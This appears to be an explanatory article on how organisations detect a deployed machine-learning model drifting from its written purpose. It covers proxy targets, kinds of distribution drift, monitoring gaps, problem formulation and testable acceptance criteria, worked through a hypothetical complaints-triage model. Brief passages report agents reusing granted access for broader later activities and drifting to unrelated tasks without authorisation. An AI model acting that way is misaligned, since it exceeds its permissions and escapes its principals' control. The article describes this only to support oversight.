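# Detecting when a deployed machine learning model has drifted from its stated purpose

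## The ways a deployed model can part from its purpose

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will get worse. Companies also hand whole tasks to language models, which produce text, and to agents, which are language models that can act through other software. Deploying a model means using it on real cases. A model's *stated purpose* is what the people responsible for it have written that it is meant to do, for whom and under what conditions.

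*Drift from purpose* is any growing departure of a deployed model's behaviour, effects or use from its stated purpose. It can go unnoticed for a long time because the numbers engineers watch usually measure other things, such as how often the predictions come true, how fast the system answers, and whether this month's data look like last year's. All of these can be satisfactory while the model fails to serve its purpose. Organisations detect drift mainly through monitoring, which is repeated measurement after launch, and *audits*, which are structured examinations of the model against stated criteria by people who did not build it.

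### From purpose to outcome

A hypothetical company receives 10,000 complaints a month and cannot deal with them all promptly. A model scores each complaint, and the 1,000 with the highest scores go to a fast-track team while the rest wait in the ordinary queue. The stated purpose is to reach customers whom waiting would seriously harm. The engineers could not train the model to predict this harm directly, because no record exists of what a delay would have caused. They instead trained it to predict whether a supervisor would escalate the complaint within 30 days, which they could look up for past complaints.

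That is the model's *target*, the measurable quantity it learns to predict or maximise. It is also a *proxy*, because it stands in for the outcome people care about. The *outcome* is what happens in the world that shows whether the model served its purpose. In this case, the outcome is whether the customers in danger got help in time.

Several steps lie between a model's purpose and its outcome. People turn the purpose into a target, and engineers fit a model to past examples of that target. More software then feeds the model its inputs and acts on its scores. Staff use the output, and this affects the customer. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, wrote most of this chain as a series of functions. X and Y are the ideal features and label, and measurement turns them into the available features and label, X̂ and Ŷ. Engineers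 want to learn a function f from X to Y, but they instead learn f̂, from X̂ to Ŷ. A last function, h, combines the prediction with outside information to produce a decision.

For the complaints model, Y is whether waiting would seriously harm the customer, and Ŷ is whether a supervisor escalated the complaint within 30 days. The function h covers the rule about the top 1,000 and what the fast-track team does next. Each step can fail even when the others work.

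### A wrong target

Suresh and Guttag give the example of using arrests to measure crime. Police arrest more people where they patrol more, so even a model that predicts arrests perfectly gives a distorted view of who commits crimes. Suresh and Guttag also describe two imaginary colleagues. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and she fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a hiring model that rates women too low. He also collects more data on women, but this doesn't help because his labels are human ratings of candidates, and the new ratings have the same bias.

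A complaints model trained on past escalations can become excellent at finding the complaints that supervisors escalate and still miss customers who need help. Supervisors escalate what they notice, such as a customer who threatens to sue or one who has rung four times. They may never notice someone who writes three flat sentences about a frozen account in the week the rent is due, so the model could miss similar complaints every month.

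A gap between the target and the stated purpose is an *objective mismatch*, whether it was there from the start or opened later. The term has an older, narrower use in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to choose actions that earn a reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will respond and then use those predictions to plan. These systems are trained to predict accurately but judged by the reward they earn on the task. In one experiment, on a simulated pole balancing on a cart, they adjusted only the last layer of a trained network and cut its task reward from 176 to 98, while its predictive score rose slightly. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys proposed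 solutions. In that setting a computer can calculate and compare predictive accuracy and task reward, but a company states its purpose in words, so someone has to investigate whether the model is serving it.

### A changed world

A target that was good enough at launch can stop being so when the world changes, and most of the technical literature on drift concerns this case. From here on, X means the inputs the model actually receives (the text of a complaint, the product, the customer's history) and Y means the target. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) starts from the joint probability of the two, which splits in two ways:

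P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

The kinds of drift correspond to the parts.

- *Data drift* is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs. The company launches an app, and complaints become shorter.
- *Label shift* is a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of the target. A billing failure doubles the share of complaints that supervisors escalate.
- *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between the inputs and the target. A new manager tells supervisors to escalate anything that mentions a journalist, so the same complaint now has a different chance of escalation.

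*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives corresponding clinical examples: a change in patient demographics, the seasonal rise and fall of flu, and a new medical guideline.

Usage of these terms varies, so readers should check how a vendor's documents define them. Dolin and colleagues use stricter definitions, in which one part changes while another stays fixed. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, use a broader definition that counts any change in the joint distribution as concept drift, and they note that a growing number of publications do the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same distinctions as the list above and calls a change in P(X) "feature drift".

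The kinds of drift also overlap. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia model whose training data contain 0.1% positive cases. In January the model suddenly flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, so P(X | Y) has not changed. But the disease is now more common, so a patient with a given cough is more likely to have it, which means P(Y | X) has changed.

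The same arithmetic works for complaints. Suppose supervisors escalate 5% of them, and the words "locked out" appear in 40% of the escalated complaints and 4% of the rest. Then the chance that a "locked out" complaint gets escalated is 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.038), or about 34%. If the escalation rate doubles to 10% and the words remain as common in each group, the chance becomes 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.036), or about 53%. The share of all complaints containing the words also rises, from 5.8% to 7.6%. One cause has changed P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X) together, so a drift alarm alone is of little help in identifying what happened.

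### Why none of these definitions mentions the purpose

The definitions include only X and the target Y, not serious harm to a customer, which is what the company cares about. If escalation was a poor proxy for that harm at launch, P(X, Y) can stay constant for years while the model keeps missing the same people.

A model can also drift from its purpose later, even if none of the three quantities changes. Suppose the supervisors have time for 500 escalations a month and always use all of it. The number of customers in real danger then doubles, but the new ones write complaints that read like everybody else's. The escalation rate stays at 5%, the inputs look the same, and the relation between the inputs and escalations doesn't change, so tests for data drift, label shift and concept drift would detect nothing.

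Monitoring can also raise false alarms. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that in models that screen toxic comments, inputs or predictions can drift with no loss of performance. Similarly, if complaints get shorter because people type them on a phone, a model may still send exactly the same customers to the fast track.

*Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) comes closer with "criterion drift", in which the data stay the same and the learning criterion changes. But this criterion is the one the algorithm optimises, it changes through the algorithm's own choices, and the definition doesn't include the people who wrote down the model's purpose.

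### A changed model, or changed software around it

A model can drift because the system itself changes, even when the conditions around it stay the same. The obvious case is a model that keeps learning after release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay adapted to what its users typed and, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), was producing racist and abusive replies within sixteen hours.

A model can also stay the same while the system around it changes. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to the company's statement as quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that such faults are easy to introduce because the company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, each with its own optimisations, and must validate any infrastructure change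 on all of them.

Adding one sentence of plain English to a model's instructions can be enough to move it away from its purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to shorten the answers of its programming tool, Claude Code, by adding a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request). The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that broader tests later found a 3 percent drop in quality, and that the company withdrew the line after four days. The line was one of three faults from that period. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal tests had missed all three, partly because staff were using different builds from the public's.

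The complaints model can also fail in more ordinary ways. If a new web form cuts off every complaint at 500 characters, a complaint with the danger explained in its last paragraph drops out of the top 1,000, even though the model file hasn't changed.

### A changed use, and a use that changes the outcome

People can also use a sound model for something other than its purpose. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a criminal risk score that was built to predict whether a person will commit a future crime, but that courts have used to help decide how long a sentence should be. At the complaints company, a manager short of staff might start closing the lowest-scored complaints unread after noticing that they rarely escalate, although nobody built or tested the model for that use.

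*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an equivalent problem with agents, in which a user grants access for one task and the agent also uses it for later, broader activities. The user never grants further access, but the original permission stays open after its conditions have changed.

Using a model as intended can defeat its purpose without lowering its measured performance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy, although it would have helped them because such tumours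 respond better to it. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its measured ability to separate survivors from non-survivors is as good as before or better.

The formal result assumes a simplified setting (one yes-or-no feature, and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one), so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The reverse can also happen, which matters for the complaints company. If the fast-track team solves a dangerous case in two days, no supervisor has reason to escalate it, and the record will contain a high score with no escalation. This counts as an error by the model, so its measured accuracy falls as the team solves more of these cases.

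### Drift and authorised change

An organisation may legitimately change a model's purpose, so a definition of drift should exclude such decisions. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) usefully defines task drift as a shift in the agent's governing objective without authorisation from an authenticated source. An agent that is fixing a login bug and goes on to update a related security library is still on its task. If it moves on to speeding up unrelated database queries, it has drifted, even if the result is useful.

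A change in how a model is used is authorised, rather than drift, if somebody with authority over the model decided on it and amended the written purpose. Suppose the complaints company's directors decide in June that the fast track should also serve small businesses at risk of closing, and they amend the written purpose to match. That change is authorised. The manager who closes low-scoring complaints unread has not changed the purpose on the company's behalf, so the practice is drift even if it saves money.

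Authorising a new purpose does not make the model fit it, though. In July the model's target is still escalation by a supervisor, so the directors' vote has created an objective mismatch. Their *baseline*, the recorded behaviour or performance they compare later measurements with, was also measured for the old purpose, so somebody has to measure a new one.

### What practitioners told NIST

The broadest recent survey of how well organisations watch for these problems comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) held three online workshops in April and May 2025 for federal agencies, outside experts and members of NIST's AI Consortium. They also reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and following citations until they had 87. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks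 by theme, and the team classified excerpts from the papers under the same themes. The paper reports a total attendance of over 250, although its figures for the three sessions add up to 216. It records what practitioners find difficult, based on notes, and does not measure how often deployed models drift.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The last column applies them to the complaints model.

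| Category | NIST's question | Something the complaints company could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | How many high-scoring complaints supervisors escalate |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Hours between a complaint's arrival and its score |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether fast-track staff understand why a complaint reached them |
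| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Whether stock phrases copied from a website push scores up |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether replies meet the regulator's deadlines |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers wait longer year after year |

The table has no row for purpose. Functionality is the closest, but "as intended" only helps if somebody wrote the intention down. The entry in the last column shows how easily people can measure the target instead of the purpose.

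NIST's participants also reported trouble with the basics of monitoring functionality. Some asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and they wanted thresholds that would trigger a review when a system strayed from its baseline. One asked how to detect "when a model becomes stale". These findings come from a handful of remarks and a few papers, so they are better evidence that the problems exist than of how common they are. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment, which suggests the problems are not rare.

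The remaining difficulty is missing ground truth, the correct answers against which to check a model's output. NIST's study relies here on Dolin and colleagues, who write that such labels are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. Their paper is about clinical prediction and expressly excludes language models, whereas NIST is mainly interested in generative systems. For those systems, Rao and colleagues add that evaluators often have no reliable reference for deciding whether an output is correct. The complaints company has both problems. Its escalation labels can take 30 days to arrive, and it will have no labels for serious harm unless someone calls the customers who waited and asks them about it.

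## How the purpose is lost between managers and engineers before launch

The complaints company wanted to find customers in danger but ended up with a model that predicts escalations. Turning a real-world problem into a prediction task is called *problem formulation*. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to know who is creditworthy and has a model predict the probability of a missed payment. Several people usually make a series of small decisions in this process, and the purpose can get lost even if each decision is reasonable.

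Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed one such project. For six months in 2017, one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American internet company, interviewing colleagues and taking notes. The project belonged to a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor or limited credit histories. CarCorp sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers.

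### A vague request

A project manager at CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The business team had long discussed quality. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Everyone agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they settled on "financeable", meaning the person could get a loan. Dealers approve loans in different ways, so the goal became to match each lead with the dealer most likely to finance it.

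Many projects start without a clear purpose. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, quote a data scientist whose typical brief was that the organisation had a lot of data and wanted someone to "do some data science to it". Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners in 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*. Thirteen of the organisations built the model first and worked out the product around it later. Their model teams might receive only some data and an instruction to predict something accurately.

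Managers tend to assume that the aim is obvious and that engineers will fill in the details. The engineers assume that whoever requested the model knows what success would look like, and they try to guess what that is. Often nobody mentions which decision the model's output is supposed to change.

Managers can also be too sure of what the data will show. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) describes a shopping start-up whose leaders believed that customers looked first at wedding dresses, then at honeymoons and finally at things for children. The leaders wanted a model to predict when a customer was starting this sequence. The technical team couldn't find the pattern in the data, and eventually suggested that it might be less common than the leaders thought. Some of the 17 people interviewed for the paper had come to treat leaders' strong intuitions as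 a warning sign, especially when those leaders knew little about data.

### The data that happen to exist

CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but to match leads with dealers it needed to know which leads each dealer had approved. Few dealers shared this, because they had little to gain. The data scientists told the business team to invest in collecting it. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could do with the data they had.

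Managers can easily assume that plentiful or familiar data will be suitable. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a study of why AI projects fail, based on 65 interviews. One interviewee, quoted in *AI Apocalypse*, described leaders who think their data are great because they get weekly sales reports. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* repeats another of RAND's examples, a shopping site that had logged which links people clicked but not what else was on the screen. Without a record of those other items, a model can't distinguish people who preferred a product from people who saw nothing better.

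Technical staff often assume that the data they receive resemble the data the model will process in use. *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (Mailach and Siegmund, 2023) quotes a speaker whose colleague trained a model that worked well until it went live. The colleague later found out by coincidence that the training data had come from only one of several streams.

Managers and engineers may also avoid discussing what the right data would cost. At CarCorp, getting it would have meant paying dealers for their approval records or offering them something else in return. If managers knew the price, they could at least decide whether the original purpose was worth it.

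### A convenient label

CarCorp had approximate credit scores for about a tenth of its leads. Credit scores weigh heavily in loan approvals, so the business team asked whether machine learning could predict the scores of the other leads. The known scores came as ranges that overlapped between suppliers, since one might use 476–525 and another 451–500. The analysts then proposed simplifying the task to predicting whether a lead's score was above or below 500, because market research and word of mouth suggested that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan.

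Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. The credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the lead was financeable, which stood in for the lead's quality. CarCorp wanted high-quality leads so that it could keep its dealers.

Suppose, for example, that 400 of 1,000 leads have credit scores above 500, and that dealers would finance 60% of these and 10% of the others. A model that sorts the leads perfectly by score sends those 400 people to dealers, who finance 240 of them. It also holds back 60 people whom dealers would have financed, a fifth of the 300 possible loans. Its accuracy is still 100%, because the test labels are also credit scores.

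The analysts could treat 500 as a fact about how dealers behave, and the data scientists as a definition the business had approved. Somebody needed to ask how often the rule was wrong. The few approval records dealers had shared might have been enough for a rough estimate.

### A technical metric

The model never came close to that perfect score. Many leads fell in the 476–525 range, on both sides of the line, and the data scientist's best attempts to separate them were only slightly better than chance. Adding free tax data didn't help. The team considered buying commercial credit data, but couldn't tell whether it would help without buying it first. The project stopped two months later.

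When the researchers asked a business analyst why the project had failed, the analyst described how hard it is to tell one kind of bad credit from another, but didn't mention whether dealers could have had better leads another way. Even people on the business side had begun to judge the project by its target.

CarCorp's project stopped because the model's accuracy was poor. The model was never deployed, so it isn't an example of a live model failing its purpose. With better data, it might have passed its tests and gone to dealers with the same untested proxies.

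ITPro retells an example of a wrong metric from RAND's study. Business leaders ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. They want the price with the greatest profit margin, but the data scientists don't know this and might pick the price that sells the most units.

Suppose a product costs £6 to supply and the number of units a shop sells is 1,000 minus 50 times the price in pounds. At £7, the shop sells 650 units and makes a profit of £650. At £13, it sells only 350 but makes £2,450, the highest possible profit. Data scientists could also misread the leaders' own wording. If they take "profit margin" to mean profit per item, they might choose £19, where the shop makes £13 on each sale but sells only 50 units, for a total profit of £650.

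Accuracy raises similar questions. One of Nahar and colleagues' interviewees had a project manager who wanted to claim that the model produced no false positives. A manager may see a false positive as a defect that a good engineer should remove, but a data scientist knows that a model usually gets fewer false positives by flagging fewer cases, and so misses more real ones. Neither can choose the right balance without knowing which mistake is worse for the people affected. At the complaints company, that means comparing an unnecessary fast-track review with a three-week wait for a customer who has no access to their money.

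According to Nahar and colleagues, data scientists may use "performance" to mean accuracy, while many software engineers take it to mean response time. A manager who hears that performance is excellent could reasonably think the model is serving its purpose.

Managers also use misleading measures. Stackpole's *What leaders still get wrong about AI* reports that MIT researchers found leaders mistaking productivity gains for strategic business value. For example, a team can answer complaints faster while still answering the wrong ones first.

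### A handover

In 18 of the 28 organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied, the team that built the model also deployed it, and usually gave the product team a software interface to it. Several model teams considered their work finished once they had delivered a model and tested its accuracy. In several organisations, the product team hadn't planned to test the whole system either. Some companies left that testing to a quality assurance department that had never tested a machine learning product.

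A manager who hears that the model passed its tests may assume somebody checked whether it helps, while the data scientists assume that checking this is the product team's job. Unless someone raises the question, nobody is responsible for measuring the outcome after launch. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any telemetry (automatic records of how a live system behaves).

The handover can also hide the earlier compromises. Suppose the data scientist at the complaints company knows that escalation is a rough substitute for harm, but the handover document lists only the inputs, the accuracy and the response time. The fast-track team sees a column headed "priority". A year later the data scientist has left, and a new manager checks for drift by comparing this month's accuracy with the accuracy at launch. Both figures measure how well the model predicts escalations, so comparing them can't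 reveal that the model was missing customers in danger from the start.

### How often the missing information concerns the purpose

Lewis and colleagues studied what information goes missing between the people who build, integrate and run machine learning systems. Between November 2019 and July 2020 they interviewed 20 practitioners for about an hour each, and asked for examples of "mismatches", their term for wrong assumptions that had caused problems. Two researchers separately checked each example against written criteria, and a third helped settle disagreements.

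One study found 140 mismatches, involving 232 pieces of information that people had not communicated. The largest share of these, 36%, concerned the trained model, including missing test cases and specifications, while 15%, or 34 pieces, concerned the task and purpose. Of those 34, 29% concerned business goals and 26% concerned success criteria, such as how to tell whether the model was working correctly. The rest concerned the model's task, how people would use its results, and legal or data policies.

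The 29% is only ten pieces of information and the 26% is nine, so a few more interviews could have changed the order. Lewis and colleagues also ran a survey with 31 responses, 15 of them from people they had already interviewed. Thirty of the 31 rated business goals as important or very important to share. But respondents rated most other kinds of information highly too, so the survey is weak evidence of which matters most.

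The bigger limitation is that the researchers counted an example only if sharing information would have prevented the problem. They left out cases such as a team that didn't have enough data. The 15% is therefore a share of the missing information behind one kind of problem, as 20 people remembered it. It doesn't measure what share of all failures comes from a misunderstood purpose.

The true share could be higher or lower. People can only report a misunderstanding they have noticed, and they have little reason to look for one while a model is meeting its target. The criteria also exclude disagreements that would remain after everyone had shared what they knew, so the study can't show how often an organisation's goals conflict. Lewis and colleagues propose recording each side's assumptions in machine-readable descriptors, which would help only with the kind of problem they counted.

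### What each side complains about

Mailach and Siegmund come closer to the managers' point of view. They analysed 73 talks (about 66 hours) from April 2020 to May 2022, from an online community for people who put machine learning into production. They identified 17 "anti-patterns", or recurring bad practices, and traced many of them to organisational and management problems.

One speaker described executives who thought of their data science team as a "money suck". The team kept asking for more data and put nothing into production, and the executives couldn't see what they were paying for. Another speaker reported getting hate mail for writing that data scientists should show a return on investment. Managers also complain of data scientists who keep improving a metric long after the improvements have stopped helping anyone.

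Data scientists also have understandable complaints about executives who wanted machine learning because competitors might have it, and managers who expected research to run like ordinary software development. In Nahar and colleagues' interviews, 19 people said that the uncertainty of machine learning made it hard to estimate how long a project would take. Some of Mailach and Siegmund's speakers linked burnout to repeated rounds of work that never produced anything useful.

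Each side also contributes to the other's problem. One speaker thought that developers chose technology for its own sake because nobody let them take part in the impact of their work. If so, managers who complain that technical staff ignore the business may have kept them away from it. On the technical side, a speaker described showing a marketing team an almost unlabelled graph of root mean square error, a measure of how far predictions are from the truth. The team had no idea what the graph was.

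*AI Apocalypse* quotes RAND's conclusion that misunderstandings about a project's intent and purpose are the most common reason for failure. But according to the same account, RAND interviewed data scientists and engineers, who may see their managers' mistakes more readily than their own. The study's well-known figure that more than 80% of AI projects fail comes from an outside estimate RAND cited, not from the interviews.

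Nahar and colleagues' sample has a similar bias, with only five managers and no clients among its 45 people. Mailach and Siegmund's speakers were mostly managers and technical leaders, but they had chosen to speak to a machine learning community. Managers who ask for one model, receive it and return to other work, such as running a call centre, are largely missing from all of this research. Mailach and Siegmund found open tension between management and data science in only seven of the 73 talks, though they warn against judging a problem's severity by how often speakers mention it.

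### Newer studies, including language models

The usual project methods still offer little help with problem formulation. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 published methods for getting from a business problem to a machine learning design. Most list the prediction task or the algorithm among the things a team should produce, but only four give partial guidance on how to choose it, and none gives systematic guidance.

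A team asked to "reduce customer churn" could predict which customers will leave, estimate how long each will stay, or sort customers into groups. SmartML, one of the four methods with partial guidance, can choose between classification algorithms but can't determine whether classification is the right task. Trabelsi and colleagues also found that the methods often list metrics without a threshold that is meaningful to the business.

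This review of written methods supports the earlier interviews, although good teams may do more than the methods require. Trabelsi and colleagues state that misalignment is a recurring cause of failure, but they draw on the same 65 RAND interviews, so their statement isn't separate confirmation.

A company that uses a language model still has to know what it wants, even though it can describe this in English instead of choosing a label. *4D-ARE* (2026) describes an agent that was meant to help bank managers review their staff's performance. A regional manager asked why the eastern region had reached only 80% of its target for deposits. The agent repeated the 80%, added that staff made 4.2 visits a week, fewer than in other regions, and advised the team to improve its figures. The data were accurate, but the manager had wanted to know the cause and what to do about it. The developers blamed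 themselves because they had never specified what the agent should reason about. This is only one scenario, but it is very similar to the older cases.

A company might instead ask an agent to formulate the problem. *OR-License* (2026) tested 11 models on projects in operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things such as schedules and deliveries. Errors in writing and delivering the program were the largest category for only two of the models. For two others, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3, about 70% of errors concerned either the objectives and preferences or the uncertainties and available information. An agent that makes these errors can write a program that runs without faults but solves the wrong problem. The percentages are shares of each model's errors and don't show how often it failed.

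The three 2026 studies therefore suggest that problem formulation is still difficult, even with language models. None of them repeats the earlier interviews in organisations that now use language models, so they can't show whether managers and technical staff understand each other better than they did in 2021.

### When the goals themselves conflict

Better communication would have helped in many of these cases. The data scientists in RAND's pricing example needed only one more sentence from the business. In Nahar and colleagues' study, the two organisations that developed the model and product in parallel reported fewer problems, partly because data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early. Two organisations are too few to prove much, but the explanation is plausible.

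Even if CarCorp's staff had understood each other perfectly, they would still have had to choose between competing goals. The first plan, to match leads with dealers, would have given more people a chance of a loan, but its model would also have learned any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The later plan would have excluded everyone it placed below a credit score of 500, but Passi and Barocas point out that it might have led dealers to consider people unlike those they had financed before. Which plan is fairer depends on whether one cares more about increasing people's chances of a loan or reducing dealers' bias. The staff never explicitly debated the ethics of either plan, and the people who wanted the loans had no say.

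Sometimes the technical staff understand the goal, but the goal itself is the problem. Passi and Barocas cite a calculation in which an American university can either give one poor student a full $20,000 scholarship or divide the money among four wealthier students, who will come if they get a discount and will pay the rest themselves. The second choice brings in an extra $240,000 over four years. A model that predicts how each applicant responds to a discount could serve the aim of raising revenue very well. Someone who thinks scholarships should help poor students would object to that aim even if the model were explained more clearly.

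Conflicts also arise between departments. Mailach and Siegmund found that teams that own data often refuse requests from other teams because supplying it takes time and doesn't improve their own results. An interviewee in Nahar and colleagues' study couldn't get data from the team that ran the company's data warehouse, its central store of records, because the project's effect on profits was hard to measure. Explaining the project again probably wouldn't have helped, but a manager in charge of both teams could have told the warehouse team to supply the data and given it time to do so.

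Suppose the legal director at the complaints company wants the fast track to catch customers who might sue, while the director of customer care wants it to catch those in danger. The fast track has 1,000 places a month, so they can't both have everything they want. They could avoid the argument by agreeing that the model should find "the most serious complaints". The data scientist would then have to choose a target for the model to predict, and would probably choose escalations because the company records them. Supervisors tend to escalate complaints from people who threaten to sue, so most of the places would go to the customers the legal director wanted, even though nobody had decided that they should.

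## Writing the purpose down so that a departure can be tested

Both directors could accept "the most serious complaints" because each could interpret it differently. A vaguer purpose, such as "improve customer experience", is easier to accept but harder to check. Suppose the complaints company adopts it. Six months later, satisfaction scores have risen because the fast-track team has been answering customers who threatened to sue, but the ordinary queue is two days slower. A customer with a frozen account has lost their flat and never filled in the survey. Managers could use the scores to argue that the model works or the slower queue to argue that it doesn't, and they couldn't settle the disagreement by consulting the written purpose.

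A purpose is testable when people can agree, before seeing any results, which results would mean failure. A statement of purpose that satisfies a regulator may still not be testable in this sense.

### What a testable statement contains

The complaints company might write:

> The model ranks new complaints from personal customers so that the fast-track team can choose which 1,000 to answer first each month. The aim is to reach customers in danger, meaning those who would lose their home, go without food, heating or medicine, or come to physical harm if they waited the usual three weeks. Staff may use the score only to order the queue, and never to close a complaint or decide compensation. We accept that up to 800 of the 1,000 complaints may come from customers who were not in danger, and that up to 2% of customers in the ordinary queue may have been in danger. We have tested the model only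 on complaints written in English and sent by web form, email or letter. Only the director of customer care may change this statement, and any change must be in writing. The director must review it every six months.

The statement has to specify the decision the score will be used for, because a score can be good enough for one decision and far too poor for another. When the score only sets the order in which complaints are read, a customer whose dangerous complaint is ranked 1,100th waits three weeks. If a manager starts closing everything below 5,000th place unread, some customers never get an answer. If the statement also lists excluded uses, the manager can't later claim that nobody had forbidden closing complaints unread.

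With limits of 800 and 2%, the data scientist no longer has to guess how to balance unnecessary reviews against missed cases.

The sentence about English and the three channels gives the conditions under which the company's test results hold. If the company starts taking complaints by voice message, nobody knows whether the model works on them, even if the scores look normal. The last sentence lets people tell an authorised change from drift.

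### Whether a number measures what its name suggests

The company still needs a way to measure danger, and a number called "danger" may measure something else. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts the methods that social scientists use for this problem. A *construct* is something people care about but can't observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. Researchers *operationalise* it by choosing things they can observe and calculating a number from them. *Construct validity* is the degree to which that number measures the construct.

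The number should also be reliable, meaning that measuring the same thing twice gives similar results. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. A number this unstable is useless for detecting drift, because nobody could tell a real change from noise.

Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity. The last column shows how they apply to the complaints company's use of escalation as a measure of danger.

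| Aspect | Question | A check on escalations |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Do experienced staff agree that the escalated cases look dangerous? |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Do supervisors escalate legal threats and miss quiet customers? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures already known to be good? | Do social workers' assessments pick out the same customers? |
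| Discriminant | Does it follow something it shouldn't? | Does escalation depend on how fluently people write? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Do escalated customers miss more rent payments? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people have good reason to believe about the construct? | Are customers without savings escalated more often? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Do customers learn to threaten to sue? |

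These checks can expose a bad target that ordinary accuracy tests miss. Jacobs and Wallach discuss American healthcare models that choose patients for extra support by predicting the cost of their care. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black, a lower share than Black Americans' worse average health would suggest. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs also differed in health. Poorer access to care had kept Black patients' past costs down, so the model could predict costs well and still misjudge who needed help.

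Agreement between two measures can be misleading if they share a flaw. Two scores that both treat arrests as crimes will tend to agree, even if neither measures crime well. Escalations would probably agree with how often a customer rang, because supervisors notice people who keep ringing.

### Five acceptance criteria for the complaints model

An *acceptance criterion* is a stated test, with a threshold, that a model must pass to count as serving its purpose. To get a baseline, the company phones 1,000 randomly chosen customers who complained before the model existed. Interviewers apply the written definition and judge that 40 of them (4%) were in danger, which suggests about 400 such customers a month.

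| Criterion | Baseline | Threshold | Interval | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers in the ordinary queue who were in danger, from 900 random calls | 4% | At most 2% | Quarterly | Director of customer care |
| Fast-track customers who were in danger, from 200 random case reviews | 4%, as if chosen by lottery | At least 20% | Monthly | Quality manager |
| Fast-track customers whom staff reach within two working days | 8% of all complainants | At least 95% | Weekly | Head of the fast-track team |
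| Complaints that staff close without opening | None | None | Weekly | Operations director |
| Complaints whose full text reaches the model | 100% in the launch test | At least 99.5% | Daily | Lead engineer |

The first criterion is checked quarterly because few customers are in danger. If 300 calls found six customers in danger, the rate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.3%, which includes the old 4%. With 18 in 900 calls, the range narrows to about 1.2% to 3.1%. Even then, a model with a true rate of exactly 2% would fail by chance in more than four quarters out of ten, so one narrow failure should prompt a closer look before anyone switches the model off. The company also has to record how many people don't answer, since a customer in serious trouble may have no working phone.

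The calls can also show whether escalation was a good target. Suppose supervisors had escalated 50 of the 1,000 complaints, including 12 of the 40 from customers in danger. In a normal month, a model that predicted escalations perfectly would put all 500 escalated complaints into the fast track, including 120 of the 400 from customers in danger. If it filled the other 500 places no better than chance, it would find about 15 more. The remaining 265 customers in danger would make up 2.9% of the ordinary queue, and only 13.5% of fast-track customers would have been in danger. The model would therefore fail the first two criteria even though it predicted escalations perfectly.

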